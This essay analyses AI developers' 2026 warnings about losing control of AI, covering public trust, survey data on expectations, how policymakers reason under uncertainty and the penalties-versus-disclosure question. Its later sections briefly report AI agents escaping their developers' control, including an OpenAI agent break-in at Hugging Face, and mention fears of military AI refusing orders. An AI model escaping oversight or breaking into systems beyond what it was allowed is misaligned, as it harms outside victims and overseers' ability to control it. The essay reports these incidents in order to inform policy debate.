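Some politicians have taken the September warning at face value. The governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, wrote, "When the biggest AI developers all agree they should slow down, they should," in a post that the Drudge Retort contributor lamplighter (2026) shared in *AI Leaders Endorse Slowdown in Their Risky Technology*. Trump, by contrast, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. The main reason to believe the developers is that a slowdown could cost them money. Amodei had also been warning about AI for years.

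Critics who see the warnings as advertising argue that a company that calls its product powerful enough to end humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely valuable. A researcher who co-wrote the paper on the United Nations compact has argued that talk of existential risk increases investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. The timing gives critics some support, because in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be record-breaking offerings. But OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

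*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and warnings grew together, which is that ChatGPT caused both. Frightening people is also a risky way to get publicity. Just before the slowdown call, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI laboratories were worried about how much the public disliked AI.

Other critics suspect that developers want rules their smaller competitors could not afford. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to influence regulation in its own favour. Rules can favour large companies. A compulsory audit costing $10 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a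 company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Amodei called for independent auditors in his essay, but someone who sincerely feared AI would want them too.

Huamani and Chan note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. To a sceptic, their failure to do so suggests that they don't mean what they say. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so an honest company might also wait for an agreement. A company would give better evidence of sincerity if it made a real sacrifice that its competitors had not, such as delaying a profitable model.

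No published poll appears to have asked people which of these explanations they believe, but many people evidently fear AI without trusting its makers. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% held both views (74 + 73 − 100). People who distrust the executives may have heard the warnings from others or reached the same conclusion on their own. Some may fear AI partly because they distrust the people building it.

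A warning can be informative even if the speaker has selfish motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 20% chance that AI is as dangerous as developers warn. They think a company would issue the warning 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, because warnings attract investors. After hearing it, they should put the chance at

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33,

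or about 33%. If they think the company would issue the warning equally often either way, they should not change their mind at all.

Coxon's resignation seems more convincing than an executive's essay because he gave up his job. But some employees of large companies will resign with public warnings whether or not the danger is real. If each of 5,000 employees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one such resignation would be over 99%. The number of these resignations, and what the employees knew, are therefore better evidence than the fact that one occurred.

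### Agreeing about the present but not the future

People may also find the warnings less urgent because they expect AI to improve more slowly than its developers expect. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what American adults and staff at Anthropic, which published the research, expect from AI. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, both surveyed in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but had very different expectations for 2030.

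| Expectation or experience | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The figures on work for the public cover only people with jobs, and the last row covers only those who use AI at work.

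Small differences in the expected rate of progress soon lead to large differences in what people expect AI to do. Suppose two people agree that AI can now do a task that takes a person one day. One expects that length to double every year, and the other expects it to double every four months. The first therefore expects that four years from now AI will handle tasks of 16 days (2⁴), while the second expects tasks of 4,096 days (2¹²), or more than 11 years. A warning about losing control of AI will sound much more urgent to the second person, even though they agree about today's models.

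Anthropic's staff may know more about where AI is heading, since they build and use the most advanced models every day. But people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join the company, and its employees have a financial interest in its success. AI may also be unusually well suited to their jobs. If anything, the comparison understates the gap between staff and the public, because only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Including them lowers the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%.

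The public also expects AI to keep advancing. When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median for the public implied American economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, much faster than usual, and the median for staff implied 17.1%.

Morning Consult, the firm that surveyed the public, repeated its questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, just after the slowdown call. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change in the survey, while the implied growth rate barely moved, to 5.6%. Executives' warnings that AI is becoming too powerful to control may have raised expectations of what it can do, but other news about AI could have had the same effect. Both samples came from online panels that people choose to join, and the questions were about AI's abilities and economic effects rather than its dangers, so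 the rise does not show that people had become more afraid.

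## How do policymakers respond when researchers say they do not know?

Some policymakers treat experts' uncertainty as a reason to act and others as a reason to wait, partly because they disagree about which mistake would be worse. Many would prefer a single confident answer. But feeling poorly informed about AI does not seem to stop officials from wanting rules. In surveys of American local officials, about half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while almost two thirds supported regulating it. Developers' own warnings had a mixed reception in 2025 and 2026, and the firmest official responses followed actual incidents.

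### Why officials want a single answer

When experts say they are unsure about AI, legislators often can't put off forming an opinion the way the public can, because a bill comes up for a vote on a fixed day and failing to decide leaves the existing law in place. Legislators must also defend their choices afterwards, and voters may not accept the experts' uncertainty as a justification.

*Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a British interview study about minimum prices for alcohol, shows how uncertainty can get left out of a political debate. One academic thought that supporters of the policy in Scotland sounded too certain when they quoted the number of lives it would save. The academic wanted ministers to acknowledge that the figure came from a model, since a confident promise invites criticism if it fails, but did not expect them to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus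 35".

Officials also have to choose among advisers whose work they often cannot check. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation describes congressional staff who come to him with little more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". An adviser who tells them nobody knows how to control future models competes with others who offer a clear answer, and someone without technical training may mistake a clear answer for a sign of expertise.

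In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), the economist Charles Manski argues that such pressures reward "incredible certitude", or exact predictions that the evidence cannot support. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what American bills would cost. In 2017 it predicted that a health bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski cites another economist's view that estimates of how tax changes affect revenue are often so uncertain that one could honestly report half or twice the published number. If that were true of the health bill, the saving could have been anywhere from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

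A former director of the office told Manski that Congress would be very unhappy to receive uncertain predictions. Economists tell a story that President Lyndon Johnson once rejected a forecast because it was a range, saying that ranges were for cattle.

Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which experts confidently make contradictory predictions. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from near zero to 99%, come close to this. An official who hears only the two extremes may conclude that the experts are useless, or pick whichever estimate suits her party.

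Giving officials a single number can save them effort and let people who disagree about a policy work from the same figure. Manski thinks these benefits are real only in limited circumstances. He also rejects the common claim that people cannot cope with uncertainty. Severe intolerance of uncertainty is part of generalised anxiety disorder, which affects at most about 7% of people at some point in their lives. Officials could still have a milder dislike of uncertainty, but Manski found that people vary a good deal in how they deal with it.

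### One decision, worked both ways

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma that arises because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Some developers faced a version of it in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards instead of waiting for proof of the danger.

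A government's choice is harder because its rules can impose large costs on other people. Suppose it has to decide this year whether to require independent safety tests before developers release their most powerful models. The tests would cost £10 billion in fees and delays. If the models are dangerous, they will do £100 billion of harm without the tests and £20 billion with them. These numbers are invented. The table gives the total cost of each choice in billions of pounds.

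| Choice | If the models are dangerous | If the models are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Require tests now | 30 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the models are dangerous, the average loss is 10 + 20p from requiring tests and 100p from waiting. Requiring tests therefore has a lower average loss if p is greater than 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%.

An official who insists on a single answer and hears that the models are probably safe will wait, because waiting costs nothing if they are safe. If the official hears instead that the chance of danger is between 5% and 40%, they learn that the right choice is unclear. Waiting is cheaper at 5%, costing £5 billion on average compared with £11 billion for testing, but testing is cheaper at 40%, costing £18 billion on average compared with £40 billion for waiting.

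When nobody can give even a range, Manski discusses a rule called minimax regret, which is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. The regret is £10 billion if the government requires tests and the models turn out to be safe, and £70 billion (100 − 30) if it waits and they are dangerous. Under this rule, the government should therefore require the tests.

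The same rule can favour waiting. If the tests cost £75 billion, perhaps because they delay valuable medical research, requiring them could lead to a regret of £75 billion. The regret from waiting could be only £5 billion, because if the models were dangerous, the total cost would be £95 billion with tests and £100 billion without them. Two officials who agree that nobody knows how dangerous AI is can therefore reasonably disagree about what to do.

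The government also has a third option. It could spend £2 billion on monitoring that, if the models are dangerous, has a 75% chance of revealing this in time to require the tests. The average cost if the models are dangerous is then

2 + 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 100 = 49.5,

and if they are safe it is 2. With the original £10 billion tests, monitoring is the cheapest of the three choices on average if the chance of danger is between about 4% and 29%. An official who has simply assumed that the models are safe would never pay for it, because she would see nothing to find out. Manski's practical objection to false certainty is that it hides options like this one.

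£100 billion is far too low an estimate of the harm from an irreversible loss of control, and a higher estimate strengthens the case for acting early. But officials who may assume any amount of harm can justify almost any rule. Northwestern University (2026) reports that Manski has suggested treating climate policy like insurance, and people consider the price when they buy insurance.

Officials who want to hear only whether something is safe may first have to define how much certainty "safe" requires. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the approach of the European Union's food safety authority, points out that the word implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once officials have defined that level, scientists can often give a plain yes or no. In the example above, the level would be a 12.5% chance of danger. A developer who says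 only "we don't know" gives officials nothing to compare with that level. Manski, in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, similarly complained that people widely acknowledged the uncertainties of the pandemic but had done little to measure them.

### Doubt as a reason for delay

Industries have also used uncertainty to delay regulation of dangers they understood fairly well. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by funding research into other causes of disease and stressing what scientists could not yet explain, such as why some smokers never fall ill. One cigarette company wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product".

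Oreskes and Conway found that some people who had worked with the tobacco industry later disputed the evidence on global warming. The physicist Frederick Seitz, for example, helped a tobacco company distribute research money and then helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which challenged climate science. Every science has unanswered questions, so anyone who demands certainty before acting can delay indefinitely.

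A request for more evidence about AI is not necessarily this kind of tactic. Researchers had strong evidence about smoking by the 1950s, but nobody has comparable evidence about loss of control of AI. The Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues for patience in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). It counts more than 800 AI bills in 44 states and Washington, DC, in the first months of 2026, and says legislators have had little chance to learn what problems need solving or what the rules would cost. This is a reasonable worry about any one bill, but waiting also has drawbacks.

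*Fostering trustworthy information*, a paper on disinformation, calls it irresponsible both to hide uncertainty and to exaggerate it for strategic reasons. One way to tell honest doubt from strategic doubt is to ask what evidence would be enough. Someone who wants to wait for proof that AI is dangerous should be able to say what would count as proof and how anyone could obtain it before the harm occurs.

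Governments have sometimes acted without proof and been right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. They had not yet established its cause when two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and research flights that produced some of the best evidence against CFCs were still going on. The countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to review the science regularly. In 1990, with much stronger evidence, they decided to phase the gases out.

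The regular reviews eased the dilemma because governments could begin with a moderate cut and tighten or relax it later. Those governments also had advantages that AI regulators lack. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and chemists expected to find substitutes.

Acting early has also gone wrong. In 1976 an American soldier died of a new strain of swine flu, and some scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme that December after doctors reported cases of a paralysing illness among them. The virologist Albert Sabin came to favour making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. Like the monitoring in the worked example, this would have prepared the government for a pandemic without committing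 it to the whole programme.

### Experiments with policymakers

Researchers have tested how policymakers handle uncertainty, though not about AI. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti offered 80 people at the 2015 Paris climate conference a chance to win €50 by betting on the colour of a ball. They could draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Participants chose which colour to bet on, so picking a colour by coin flip would give them a 50% chance of winning with either urn. Even so, 57.5% preferred the urn with known odds, and only 15% preferred the other.

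In another version, one expert thought that an urn held only red balls and a second thought it held only black ones. About 51% preferred known odds to this urn, so disagreement between experts deterred roughly as many people as ignorance did. Among 189 university students, the corresponding figures were 70% and 62%, which suggests that the policymakers minded uncertainty somewhat less. However, only 43 of the 80 were climate negotiators, and others were campaigners or researchers. It is also unclear what such a preference would mean for AI. An official who dislikes unknown odds might want strict limits on a poorly understood technology, or might be wary of untried rules.

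Policymakers may also give expert forecasts too little weight. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the same conference how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100. They then showed the policymakers the range of warming that the main climate models predicted for a particular path of emissions, and asked how likely each amount was on that path. Only 19% roughly adopted the models' forecast, and 18% gave the same answers as before. On average, the policymakers' answers stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecast.

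Active negotiators changed their estimates less than other policymakers, perhaps because they did not want to depart from their country's official position. People who saw each model's prediction as well as the overall range came closer to the forecast. If this also holds for AI, showing officials individual experts' estimates may work better than giving them only the highest and lowest.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 162 people at workshops on international development, including government officials, aid staff and researchers. The officials knew less than the researchers about the programmes in question, but were more certain of how well they worked. Everyone then saw new results and revised their estimates. A perfectly consistent person would do this using the formula

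new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate),

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of its variance and the study's. Suppose that an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 points, and a study finds 7. If the study is exactly as precise as her own estimate, k is 0.5 and she should move to 4.5. If the study's margin of error is twice as wide, its variance is four times as large, so k is 0.2 and she should move only to 3.

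Participants paid too little attention to the margin of error, so a study's precision affected their beliefs less than it should have. They ended up overconfident, and good news changed their minds more than bad news did. Researchers had these biases to about the same extent. Vivalt and Coville found that people gave more weight to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of its margin of error.

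### What officials say about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of officials' views on AI. It covered 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

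Across both years, 64% of officials supported regulation and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so at least 16% must have held both views (64 + 52 − 100). These officials did not think they had to understand AI before somebody regulated it. Most also did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they could support regulation without having to write it.

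Uncertainty may have made early AI legislation easier. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The parties often cooperated at first, partly because neither had a settled position on AI and both were willing to defer to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and AI became part of older partisan disputes. An expert who admits ignorance may therefore get a fairer hearing before politicians have taken sides. But only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

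Surveys from 2026 are smaller or less detailed. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March poll answered by 40 state legislators. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, while Republicans preferred the states (40%) to the federal government (28%). At least a fifth of each party was undecided. Only 8% of Republicans wanted no regulation, even though Donald Trump had told states a few months earlier not to regulate AI.

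In another survey, HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% of congressional aides wanted a mixture of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. In April, only 11% of the senior staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought a federal framework for AI was likely to pass before the next Congress.

The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reproduces an account of an April discussion at which members of Congress each described their fears about AI. These included government staff entering sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography of real people, and military AI refusing, on moral grounds, an order to kill.

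None of these surveys asked officials how they would respond to a developer that admitted it might be unable to control its models, but British politicians have had to respond to similar doubts. A House of Lords Library briefing tells members that experts have found ways loss of control could happen in theory, but that its likelihood is uncertain. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told parliament in December 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the government had to take the possibility seriously.

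Some British politicians have gone further and called for regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is leading a push for it through the campaign group ControlAI. By May 2026, ControlAI said that 125 parliamentarians had signed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Its staff had briefed many politicians individually about the risk of extinction. The signatures therefore show that some politicians will act on an uncertain danger when a campaigner explains it to them, but not how most would react.

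### The American political response

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was afraid of it. In response, White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

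Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a single national standard. He pointed out that California's safety law, which the company had supported, exempted businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not burden start-ups. His reply answers the complaint about start-ups but not the accusation about Anthropic's motives.

The Trump administration continued to oppose state AI laws. The president signed an executive order in December 2025, and the White House followed it in March 2026 with a framework for national rules that would be "minimally burdensome" to AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies. States kept legislating, and Fortune (2026) reported that by June they were considering what to require of developers to prevent a catastrophe, while Congress had stalled.

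Trump's tone changed in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

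Trump had therefore accepted that AI needs some management without accepting strict rules. It is unclear what changed his tone. The developers' warnings may have contributed, but the midterm elections, talks with China or the escapes of AI agents in July may have too.

### Do penalties make companies less candid?

Those escapes also led to legal action. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state sued the company on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed such escapes.

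Penalties could discourage companies from reporting problems and even from looking for them, which is harder for a regulator to detect. Anthropic found one of its incidents only by searching old transcripts, and a company that expects a fine for whatever it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly. To avoid this, American aviation authorities have let pilots send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

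On the other hand, a company that could escape punishment by confessing would have less reason to prevent incidents, and its victims might get no compensation. Disclosure is also not always voluntary, since California's law and the EU's AI Act both require developers to report certain serious incidents. In OpenAI's case, the break-in had an outside victim, so the company could hardly have counted on keeping it secret.

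Whether a penalty discourages disclosure depends largely on the chance that the authorities would find out anyway. Suppose that an incident carries a fine F, that hiding it carries an additional fine C, and that the chance of discovery is q. Disclosing costs the company F, while hiding costs q × (F + C) on average. Disclosure is cheaper if

C > F × (1 − q) ÷ q.

If the fine for the incident is €100 million and the chance of discovery is 25%, the additional fine for hiding it has to exceed €300 million. If outside auditors and whistleblower protection raise the chance of discovery to 80%, the additional fine only has to exceed €25 million. The formula leaves out damage to a company's reputation, which could raise or lower the additional fine needed.

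Experience in medicine suggests that candour need not do serious harm to an institution. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. The result also may not carry over to officials such as state attorneys general, who may be harder to satisfy than injured patients.

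Regulators can also punish false reassurance more heavily than an honest admission. The convictions after the L'Aquila earthquake concerned misleading reassurance, and they may have made Italian officials more willing to issue warnings. An AI company would have more reason to admit what it doesn't know if it faced large penalties for calling an untested model safe and small ones for promptly reporting a failed test. It is too early to tell whether the action against OpenAI and Anthropic has made developers more guarded, and incidents that companies don't disclose will be hard to count.
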